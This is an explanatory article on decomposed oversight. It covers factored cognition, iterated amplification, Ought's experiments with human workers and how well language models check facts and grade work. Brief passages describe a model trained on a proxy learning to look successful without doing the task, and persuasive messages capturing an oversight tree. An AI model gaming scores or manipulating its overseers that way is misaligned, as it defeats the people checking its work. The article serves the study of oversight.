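# Using language models to answer sub-questions in decomposed oversight

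## What are factored cognition and iterated amplification?

Factored cognition solves a hard thinking task by breaking it into many small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little beyond that one task. Iterated amplification trains an AI model on the results. A person answers hard questions with the help of many calls to the model, developers train the model to give those answers directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Ought, a non-profit research group, developed factored cognition, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification. Both are forms of decomposed oversight, the practice of judging or producing an answer by splitting the task into smaller questions that are easier to answer or check. In the early plans, people would answer these smaller questions, but language models can now answer them too.

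Factored cognition and iterated amplification both address the problem of training models on tasks that are too large for one person to judge. Training a model requires some way to tell how well it did. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can say what is in a photograph. But *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network as "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do them nor take in enough of the material to judge someone else's attempt. Developers usually fall back on a proxy they can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a model trained hard on the proxy may learn to look successful without doing the task well.

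Their alternative is to split the judgment into smaller questions. For example, nobody can say at a glance which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, but the comparison breaks into usefulness, total cost and risks. Cost breaks into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction cost breaks into finding similar projects and working out how this one differs. Further splitting eventually reaches questions that a person could answer in an afternoon. Combining the answers still takes value judgments, such as how to weigh a saving today against a repair bill in twenty years, so the task does not become mechanical. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient, as long as the sub-answers help at all.

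Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, presents the same idea as a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer alone in 15 minutes with a computer. It then supposes that during those 15 minutes you could give 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of their own, and see their replies immediately. Finally, each copy gets 100 copies too. The problem is to work out which additional questions you could then answer and which you never could.

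### A question tree about creatine

Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer*, a programming tutorial from September 2022, runs the procedure on a question small enough to follow by hand: what effect does creatine, a supplement popular with athletes, have on cognition? A language model performs every step. The tutorial dates from the time of GPT-3, so its answers don't indicate how a 2026 model would reply, but they show what each part of the procedure does.

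Depth is the number of levels of questions below the top one. At depth 0, the program gave the model the question directly, and the model's output was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia.

At depth 1, the program uses the model in three roles. The decomposer receives the top question and an instruction to write two to five sub-questions, each phrased so that someone who has never seen the original could answer it. In the example run in *Asking subquestions*, it wrote five, asking what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what the benefits are, and what the side effects are. Each sub-question goes to an answerer, which is the same model in a fresh call containing only that sub-question. The recomposer then receives the original question, with the five sub-questions and their answers above it as background,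 and writes the answer that the user sees.

Depth 2 repeats this process one level down, so each sub-question goes through its own decomposer and recomposer before its answer returns to the level above. In code, the function that answers a question calls itself on the sub-questions with the depth reduced by one, and stops splitting questions when the depth reaches zero. The top question, its sub-questions and their sub-questions form the question tree.

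| Depth | Model calls, if every split gives five sub-questions | Final answer, in substance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Creatine improves cognition in people with dementia |
| 1 | 7 | Mixed: some studies find better memory and reaction time, others find nothing; it may vary by person |
| 2 | 37 | Inconclusive: some studies find a benefit in healthy adults, others find nothing; more research needed |

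The answers grow more cautious down the table, but the tutorial does not check them against the medical literature, so it does not show whether they also grow more accurate. The third sub-question only slightly rewords the top question, and the reply to it, printed in *Answering subquestions*, already contains nearly everything in the depth-1 answer, including the points about memory and reaction time. Rewording the question may therefore have helped as much as splitting it.

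The same printout shows a drawback of isolating the answerers. Each saw its own sub-question but not the top question or the other branches. One wrote without qualification that creatine improves cognition in healthy adults, while another wrote that some studies had found no significant effect. Only the recomposer could detect the disagreement.

Each sub-question is answered in isolation mainly so that somebody can check the step. If the answerer had only one short question, a reviewer who reads that question has seen everything the answerer was given. An answerer that does not know the top question also cannot slant its reply towards the conclusion it expects there. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning* uses the same method, called factored decomposition, in which each sub-question gets a new context. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model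 instead writes all its steps in one response.

However, a worker who does not know what a question is for may give a useless answer, and one of the primer's exercises is to show answerers the higher-level questions that theirs came from. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought raises a worse possibility: every worker could act sensibly given what they see, and the overall result could still be wrong because nobody sees the whole task. The document also describes how to handle text that is too long for any one worker. Workers can pass along a pointer, which is a reference to the text that the next worker may open in part or pass on unopened, so they can break down a question about a book without any of them reading the whole book.

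### Humans consulting HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), a post first published in January 2016, describes an idealised version of the tree that is infinitely deep. Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. The Hugh whom the machine imitates can then consult a machine too, which imitates a Hugh with a machine, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH(Q) is the answer a human H gives to question Q when H can ask HCH further questions. Nobody could build HCH, but Christiano offers it as the best precise definition he knows of a person's "enlightened judgment", meaning what they would conclude with far more thought than they can give.

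Ought's taxonomy describes a finite version of HCH. The top worker has a budget of n calls to other workers and decides how much of it each sub-question may use. HCH is the case where n has no limit.

Readers of the post found two problems with the definition. The first is that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no Hugh ever works on it. One commenter proposed that Hugh answer the questions he can and split only those he can't. The second problem is harder to fix. More than one set of answers can satisfy the definition, and some of them are bad, such as a reply so persuasive that any Hugh who reads it gives the same reply himself. Christiano agreed that H alone does not determine what HCH is unless every chain of sub-questions ends, and that ruling out a bad solution would take work.

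The same thread contains a rare estimate of how much factored cognition could achieve. A commenter asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could pass down ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was also less optimistic, arguing that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or some three million years. All of factored cognition rests on the assumption that this many disconnected days can add up to one physicist's education, and the total doesn't show whether they can.

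### The amplification and distillation loop

Since nobody can hire a billion Hughs, iterated amplification puts a trained model in place of everything below the top worker. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's proposal, gives the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

```
A = an untrained model
repeat:
    B = Amplify(H, A)   # person H answers questions, calling A many times
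    A = Distill(B)      # train A to give B's answers in one step
```

Distillation means training a model to produce in one step what a slower process produced in many. In the first round A's replies are noise, so H ignores them and answers alone, and A learns to copy H's answers to easy questions. In the next round H can take a slightly harder question and split it into easy ones that A can now answer. Christiano and colleagues describe A as chasing a moving target, because H with A's help stays modestly ahead of A alone. If A imitated perfectly and H called it twice per question, A after n rounds would stand in for a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds that would be 1,023 people, although each answer along the way would take one person and two calls to A.

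AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in much the same way. A slow search through possible moves improved on the network's first prediction, and training taught the network to predict the result of the search. The rules of Go determine who wins, whereas iterated amplification has no external standard for a good answer and relies on how H chooses sub-questions and weighs the replies.

The model can learn from the amplified person by copying their answers, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification. Christiano and colleagues also used copying, but they expected that in many real applications the amplified person would instead score the model's answers, and the model would be trained to score well. Scoring is riskier because it rewards the model for whatever the scorer likes, including mistakes.

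The hope is that the model becomes more capable with every round of the loop while people can still trust it, by an argument that works like a proof by induction. The first model copies a careful person on easy questions, so people can trust it about as far as they trust that person. If they can trust the current model, they can also trust a person who consults several copies of it, and therefore a new model trained narrowly to reproduce the answers that person gives with the copies' help.

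*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives two conditions that still have to be met: Amplify must not introduce aims that H would reject, and neither must Distill. A third condition is that at least some people, given enough assistants, memory and time, can solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. The post describes all three as probably necessary but probably not sufficient. Even small risks would also accumulate over many rounds. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing a lasting fault, the model would have a 37 per cent chance of being free of such faults after 100 rounds.

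### Where a model can take the worker's place

In the creatine example, the model answers while the scheme runs, which puts the accuracy of the individual answers at risk. Ought's taxonomy, written with human workers in mind, notes that one wrong reply can spoil the overall result if the colleague who reads it isn't careful enough. When a single model fills every role, a gap in its knowledge can also appear in every branch that touches the subject, and again in the recomposer that should notice it. A person who doubts the final answer can still read every question and reply that led to it.

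Distillation removes that record, because a model that has learned to imitate recorded answers replaces a whole tree with one step. Christiano and colleagues say the trained model will generally not follow the decomposition used to train it. They consider this a strength, since solving a problem whole often takes far less computation than solving it in pieces. But an overseer then has no steps to inspect and has to trust that the imitation still works on questions unlike the recorded ones. Their design also trains a second model to imitate H's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the replies. Only those decisions define a good answer, so a flaw in the second model changes what the main model learns to aim at. The developers have to keep updating the second model with new decisions from H, because the sub-answers it responds to change as the main model improves.

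A model can also act as a verifier, checking steps that somebody else produced. The primer tests this on a school maths problem about sharing out cookies, where the right answer is 6. The model gave that answer a 7 per cent chance of being correct when shown it alone, and 32 per cent when also shown the working. When the program asked about each of the four steps in turn, assuming the earlier ones were right, the model gave 76, 57, 51 and 83 per cent. Every step was correct, yet the four figures multiply to 18 per cent. Ought leaves it as an exercise to explain how anyone could then become confident in a long argument. Verification is the last safeguard, and a poor verifier rejects good work or, worse, approves a bad step and passes it upwards. If the same model wrote the step, it may well miss the mistake for the same reason that it made it.

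The primer put these ideas into practice with programs called recipes, which describe how to break down a task. Each human worker in the older designs becomes a function that sends text to a model and gets text back. A later chapter, *Amplification Revisited*, has the reader extend a recipe so that it asks its sub-questions in sequence, letting each depend on earlier replies, and can also search the web or run a calculation. Ought wrote programs like this to make supervision possible, because people can inspect their explicit steps, whereas a system trained only on final results lets people inspect only those results.

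By then Ought had been working on factored cognition for more than four years, at first using only human workers. In 2018 no model could do a worker's job on open-ended questions, so a trial with models would mostly have measured how weak the models were. In its first training experiments, also in 2018, OpenAI replaced the person with a hand-coded algorithm to avoid the complications a real human would bring. The central claim of factored cognition is that people who each see only a fragment of a problem can together do what none of them could do alone. This claim doesn't involve machine learning, so Ought could test it with human workers, a time limit and a web app.

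## What did experiments with human workers show?

Ought described two trials with people in detail, and neither gave factored cognition strong support. In 2018, programmers working in ten-minute turns solved 4 of the 40 maths problems they started. In a trial published in 2020, judges who each saw one step of an argument about a film review could tell some false claims from true ones. Their accuracy ranged from 69 per cent to little better than chance, depending on how Ought combined their ratings. Some of the failures came from splitting up the work, and others from the people or the rules of the trial.

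### Programming in relay

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes the programming trial, which ran from September to November 2018. The 103 volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of maths problems that can be solved with short programs. One simple puzzle is to count the ways of writing one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the problem, a document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the notes and code, and the chain continued until someone's program produced the right answer. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

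The players put in a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range for one person working alone. Only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people. Some of the 36 failures may therefore have happened only because no more players were available. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient when working in relay, and they say "probably" because they made no rigorous comparison.

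The results on individual problems are more informative than the total. On Prize Strings, players built on each other's work and quickly reached the right answer. On Pandigital Step Numbers, 41 players worked in turn for nearly seven hours without fixing a bug that was confined to one line of code. By then the program was so large that a new player had little chance of finding the bug in ten minutes.

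One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending a whole turn reading. They made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and a programmer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

Factored cognition aims to produce jobs of this kind, but the relay did not require them. Players could read everything their predecessors had left and had to decide for themselves what to do next, so the trial tested how well people take over a half-finished project more than how well they answer isolated sub-questions. Goldhaber wrote afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame, and that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question.

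### Arguments about film reviews

Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes the relay as a short exploratory project. Ought's main tool was Mosaic, a web app in which people split a question into a tree of sub-questions and each worker sees only one part. At first, participants used these trees to produce answers. By October 2019, according to *What we do and why* (2019), Ought had switched to splitting up the evaluation of work experts had already done. This is closer to the position of an overseer who must judge a capable model's answer but can't write a better one.

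William Saunders and colleagues at Ought published the main result in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read one of 51 Roger Ebert film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to judge the claim at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, and this verdict served as the correct answer.

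The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a claim tree. The claim sits at the top, sub-claims support it, and short quotes from the review support each sub-claim. A second expert who had also read the review added rebuttals, which were quotes chosen to undermine a step, for instance by showing that a supporting quote was out of context. Each tree came in three versions:

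- At depth 0, a judge saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, a judge saw the claim with quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, sub-claims stood between the claim and the quotes, and different steps went to different judges.

The judges never saw the review. For a lower step, a judge read one sub-claim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true. For the top step, a judge read the main claim, the sub-claims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming all the sub-claims were true. At least four people rated every step.

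Ought passed a step if a given percentile of the judges' ratings was above a threshold. If four judges gave 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. The whole claim counted as true only if every step passed, so judges could reject a false claim by catching one bad step. But true claims also fail more often as trees grow. If judges wrongly rejected one sound step in ten, independently of each other, a true claim with four steps would fail 34 per cent of the time. Ought accepted this because it cared most about not approving false claims.

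### How well the judges did

Ought analysed 2,722 judgments and 49 of the 51 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, but the published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
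|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both, and when they had to choose, they chose correctly for 20 of the 51 claims. The accuracy of 0.55 at depth 0 comes from rejecting nearly every claim, since rejecting all of them would have scored 0.51.

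The improvement at depth 2 shows that evidence helps judges, but it only weakly suggests that splitting the argument does. Results were nearly as good at depth 1, where each judge saw the whole argument in one step, and Ought says its data don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. The comparison also slightly favoured depth 2, because judges of the top step could see up to 600 characters of text, compared with 400 at depth 1.

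All these figures depend on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. For each depth, it chose the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. At depth 2, these were the 1st percentile and 23 per cent. A depth-2 tree had about 32 ratings on average, so one judge's very low rating could get a claim rejected.

Keeping the 1st percentile and raising the threshold to 29 per cent lowered accuracy only to 0.67. But accuracy fell to 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, and to 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75 per cent. In both cases, four in ten accepted claims were false. Few settings worked well, and Ought called the method brittle.

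The evidence that judges could recognise bad steps is somewhat better. Ought scored each step by the 25th percentile of its ratings. At least one step scored below 25 per cent in 9 of the 25 trees for false claims, but in only 1 of the 24 trees for true claims. If Ought had fixed those cut-offs in advance, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 150 trials. Rejecting only the trees with such a step would still have accepted 16 of the 25 false claims.

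### Why the judges made mistakes

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average rating was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false. That's why Ought did better with a low percentile of the ratings than it would have with the average. Ought suspected that participants found the task unclear, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

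To study individual mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It counted nine false claims accepted and twelve true claims rejected. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked that part of a claim had no supporting evidence. Eight of the nine also involved steps that were still too complex.

One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. They didn't show that the reviewer wanted the politics to spread, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap, because rebuttals could contain only quotes, and no sentence in the review stated what the reviewer had left out.

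A different problem affected the claim that a film features "a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who sees only these phrases might reasonably picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The clues to their age were scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't easily fit them into a rebuttal of 200 characters. Ought describes the general pattern as a claim that is more than 60 per cent likely to be true given the quote alone, but less than 10 per cent likely given the quote and the whole review.

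Judges also rejected some true claims because the supporting evidence was spread across a passage. One review had a paragraph about the everyday rudeness that a woman called Ruth puts up with until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole made the film sound good, but no single sentence gave much indication of its quality. In six of the twelve wrong rejections, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small tree. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve.

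Even the better results may not carry over to other claims. The same expert wrote both the claim and the argument for it, had been told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree, and knew the purpose of the trial. Some judges also worked on several steps of the same tree, although Ought discarded ratings from those who said this had affected them.

Ought hoped to go on to trees of depth 5 and to claims about whole collections of books, but its list of posts moves from this report to forecasting and then to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. In a later comment on Evans's announcement, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether this was the final update, since the results did not seem very conclusive.

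By August 2022, Ought was using models as the workers. Its staff explained in *AMA Ought*, a public question-and-answer session, how Elicit might determine whether a study was double-blind. One sub-question would be whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, and a model would answer with a confidence level and the relevant phrases.

### Wentworth's case against splitting problems

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth cited the relay in an argument against the whole approach. He called the argument a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were more favorable. He argued that companies have strong incentives to divide thinking work into separate pieces but still do it badly, so a system of human-like workers should have the same trouble. For example, a business owner and a lawyer usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law, because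 the lawyer doesn't fully know what the owner wants. Wentworth agreed that some problems split well, such as the work on an assembly line, but he argued that a plan for making AI safe could fail if it ran into even one essential problem that people can't split without missing something crucial.

According to one relay participant, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the problem alone. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* is more positive, reporting that players made cumulative progress on some problems. Because each problem had so few turns, the relay gives little reason to change what one already believes about companies.

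Wentworth also argued that a large tree would select for persuasive messages. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive enough, each worker above passes it on, whether or not it is correct. Because workers choose what to send upwards, the messages that reach the top are the ones that people found hardest to ignore. This could happen even if every worker meant well, and in a tree with billions of workers, even a rare kind of message would appear many times.

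Ought's trials could not test this. In the film-review trial, only the judges' numbers affected the verdict. Their explanations went to the researchers, so no argument could pass up the tree. A real system could also restrict workers to numbers, but it would lose any information that a number can't express.

Dai replied that Wentworth had not explained why lessons from human institutions should apply to HCH, the idealised tree of copies of one person. Employees have different interests and their time is expensive, whereas copies would share aims and cost little, so the tree could have as many coordinators as it needed. Dai also pointed out that economic models of why organisations are inefficient generally assume that the participants want different things, and that most of the inefficiency disappears without that assumption.

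Wentworth answered that information is at least as big a problem as motives. Even colleagues who want the same thing have to find out whose work helped and how much each task burdens the others. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described housemates who trusted each other completely during the pandemic but spent hours every week negotiating which risks each could take. They saved most of that time by putting a price on infection risk and letting everyone decide for themselves. Dai thought a tree with unlimited free labour could do this kind of coordination. He was sceptical about HCH himself but thought Wentworth was too confident.

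Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that if one model fills every role, its developers have to work out a good way of cooperating only once, whereas a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth accepted this point but said that anyone relying on it should already be testing it with people. Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played.

Dai's reply is convincing about office politics but weaker on missing information, because a copy of you that has read only one paragraph of a review still doesn't know what the others contain.

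### Which failures came from the splitting

A mistake is the judge's fault if a perfect reasoner would have avoided it with only the text that the judge saw. The judges were at fault in the example of the film banned in China, because the gap between the sub-claims and the claim was visible in the text. They were also responsible for much of the disagreement and for believing too readily, while the experts were responsible for the badly built trees.

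The case of the high-school activists is different. Even a perfect reasoner who saw only the two quotes would have thought the claim fairly likely, because neither contained the evidence against it. A judge more suspicious of short quotes might have rejected it, but would also have rejected many true claims. Splitting the task caused both this failure and the trouble with Ruth's film. Longer quotes might have helped, as might rebuttals in the expert's own words, which Ought proposed allowing. A language model can now read a whole review at once, so it wouldn't need to split this task. The same problem would return with material too long for the model or for the person checking it.

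Both the players' skill and the ten-minute limit contributed to the relay's failures. A better programmer might have found the bug that remained for 41 turns, but every player had to spend much of the turn catching up. A model would need less time for this because it reads far faster than a person, but someone still has to write notes that contain what the next worker needs.

Ought published its trees, ratings and explanations, so anyone could test language models on the same steps with about 300 short questions. Nobody appears to have published such a rerun, but two papers do something similar with other material. In *ART* (2026), models score how well each argument supports a claim and compare supporting arguments with opposing ones. In *ToE* (2026), a model splits a claim into two to four sub-claims and gives each a weight, whereas in Ought's trial a single failed step decided the verdict.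 A rerun of Ought's trial would have to include the depth-0 version, because the reviews may have been in the models' training data, and the models could then recognise a false claim without using the argument.

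## Do models answer sub-questions as well as human workers do?

Models answer small questions nearly as well as people when there is a source to check against. By 2025, a model that graded medical answers agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But the physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of cases, so matching them is a modest achievement. Some of the best-known figures also compare only totals, so a model's mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

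### Checking a biography fact by fact

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked people and models whether Wikipedia supported each of many individual statements. The statements came from biographies that three AI systems wrote of 183 people. The biographies contained an average of between 26 and 41 separate facts, depending on the system. Sentences often mixed true and false facts (40 per cent did in ChatGPT's biographies), so a single verdict on a whole sentence would have been misleading.

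InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into single facts, and human annotators corrected the list. A second group of annotators then searched Wikipedia and marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's score is the average share of facts marked as supported. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent.

The human checking cost $4 per biography, or about 10 to 15 cents per fact. Two annotators separately checked a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of it, depending on which system had written the text. The choice of subject helped, because biographies are full of names and dates. The scoring method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same three assumptions.

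Min and colleagues then replaced the second group of annotators with models. The table shows how far each checker's overall score was from the human score, in percentage points.

| Checker | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT, with passages from Wikipedia | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
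| Small Llama model, with passages and a second test | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |

The second test hides each word of a fact in turn and uses another model to estimate how likely that word was. A fact counts as supported only if it passes both tests.

Access to the source made a large difference. ChatGPT accepted 90 per cent of the facts in biographies it had written when it worked from memory, and 65 per cent when it was given passages from Wikipedia. The human annotators accepted 58 per cent. The paper's main claim is an error below 2 per cent, but no single checker achieved this for all three systems. Someone would need the human labels to choose the right checker for each system.

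The coin flip shows a bigger problem with this measure, which is that a total can be nearly right when many of the individual answers are wrong. Its random answers come within 8 points of the human score for InstructGPT simply because about half of InstructGPT's facts were true. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than the Llama model did, although its totals were often worse. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were false facts that it accepted, which made its totals too high, while the Llama model's mistakes went both ways and largely cancelled out.

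The Llama checker may be good enough to rank systems. But in a question tree, the recomposer uses individual sub-answers, so rejecting a true fact in one branch doesn't make up for accepting a false one in another. Accepting false claims is also the error that Ought most wanted to avoid in its film-review trial. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than these checkers, which date from early 2023, but any checker's mistakes can cancel out in its totals.

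Splitting the text into facts also caused some problems. If a biography mentions a film that doesn't exist, the next fact might be that the film won two awards, which nobody can look up. Annotators marked such facts as irrelevant. Checking each fact also can't reveal what a text leaves out. One biography of Mary I of England accurately described her exclusion from the succession but never explained how she was restored to it and became queen.

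The comparison is weaker evidence on whether models can split text into facts. Min and colleagues describe InstructGPT's lists of facts as close to human ones, but the human annotators started from InstructGPT's lists, so the two were bound to be similar.

SAFE, a later checker by Wei and colleagues (2024), uses Google Search. *FactAlign* (2024) tests a version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia instead. The two versions' counts of supported facts per text correlated at 0.93, but their counts of unsupported facts correlated at only 0.82. This compares two automated checkers, so it doesn't show which was right, but they agreed less about the errors an overseer is looking for.

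### What an agreement figure can hide

Suppose a person checks 100 claims and finds 90 true and 10 false. Two models then check the same claims. Model A accepts all the true claims but catches only 2 of the false ones. Model B catches 8 of the false claims but wrongly rejects 6 true ones.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims missed | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Raw agreement with the person | 92% | 92% |
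| Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| F1 for true claims | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| F1 for false claims | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which the model and the person gave the same verdict. It is 92 per cent for both models, even though Model A misses four times as many errors as the other. A model that accepted every claim would score 90 per cent.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. It is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the raw agreement and e is the agreement expected if the two checkers accepted claims at random but at their actual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Model A accepts 98 per cent of claims and the person accepts 90 per cent, so they would agree on 88.4 per cent by chance alone, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

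F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Its value depends on which verdict is treated as a success. Model A scores slightly higher than Model B when that verdict is "true", but much lower when it is "false". Some studies report macro F1, the average of these two scores, which is 0.65 for Model A and 0.81 for Model B. An overseer who wants to catch errors should look at recall for the false claims, which is 20 per cent for Model A and 80 per cent for Model B.

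*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to sort grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The three models agreed 80 per cent of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65 per cent agreement. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.43, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude labelled 91 per cent of the criteria normative, compared with 71 per cent for Gemini.

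### Grading by many small criteria

Graders can catch omissions by checking work against a list, written in advance, of what it should contain. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used such lists to test whether AI agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours. The OpenAI team therefore worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric, a tree of requirements that ends in small pass-or-fail questions. They kept splitting requirements until they thought an expert familiar with the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these bottom-level requirements, and the grade for each higher-level requirement is a weighted average of the grades directly below it.

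Each call to the grading model contains the paper, the whole rubric, the requirement being graded and the ten most relevant files from the attempt, so the model does not work in an isolated context. Grading one attempt took about 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) of input. Papers have 416 requirements on average, so that is roughly 120,000 tokens per requirement. This makes each grade harder to inspect than it would be if the model worked in isolation.

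To test the grader, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and treated their own grades as correct. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved an F1 of 0.83 for $66 per paper. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, GPT-4o scored 0.73 for $120, and random grading scored 0.49. They call the o3-mini grader "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge", but say it is less accurate than an expert and its grades can vary between runs. They had not yet tested it on attempts designed to fool it.

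The grader misjudged about one requirement in six. Averaging over hundreds of requirements doesn't necessarily remove such errors. Suppose an attempt meets 21 per cent of its requirements, all equally weighted, and the grader misjudges 17 per cent of both the met and the unmet ones. The attempt would score about 31 per cent, because the grader would wrongly pass more requirements than it wrongly failed. The real grader was probably stricter than this on poor attempts, since three of the six models tested as agents averaged under 5 per cent.

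HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test of medical answers, can be used to compare models with several experts at once. Its data include 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians, who read a conversation and a chatbot's reply and judged whether the reply met a given criterion. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 as a grader and agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other. Since 77 per cent of the physicians' decisions were "met", a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44.

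Physicians who graded the same reply on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Most cases had two graders. Two people who each randomly answered "met" 77 per cent of the time would agree in 65 per cent of cases, so the physicians' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.4. Judges in Ought's film-review trial also disagreed widely, but the physicians were professionals with written criteria.

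Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in grades, so replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. The criterion explained 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case or was random. Medical specialty and the wording of the criteria explained very little of the disagreement.

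One of their results is relevant to isolated answerers. The odds of disagreement did not change when the medicine itself was uncertain, but they were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. Splitting a question can remove this kind of context, although in HealthBench the information was missing from the patient's conversation rather than hidden by anyone. Missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the overall variation, so supplying it would leave most disagreements in place.

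Models can be at least as consistent as clinicians on this kind of work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which a jury of several models scored 0.47 on a measure of reliability where 1 is perfect, while clinicians compared with each other scored 0.43. Both scores are too low to rely comfortably on a single grade.

### Who is right when a model and a person disagree?

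If the human label is correct by definition, a model can never be better than the people it is compared with. Suppose every HealthBench case had a right answer and each physician found it 87 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two physicians would then agree on 77 per cent of cases, which is close to the observed rate. A perfect grader would agree with any one physician on only 87 per cent of cases and would appear wrong on the rest. A model that made the same mistakes as the physicians could look better than the perfect grader.

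Somebody has to go back to the evidence to settle who was right. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts from PerplexityAI's biographies that annotators had marked as not supported, and found that the annotators were wrong about three. In one case, the fact that Zamfir Arbore had worked for a newspaper was on the newspaper's Wikipedia page but not on his. Another seven facts were judged false only after someone had read a whole page and found no mention of them. A model or person who sees only a few passages can't do that.

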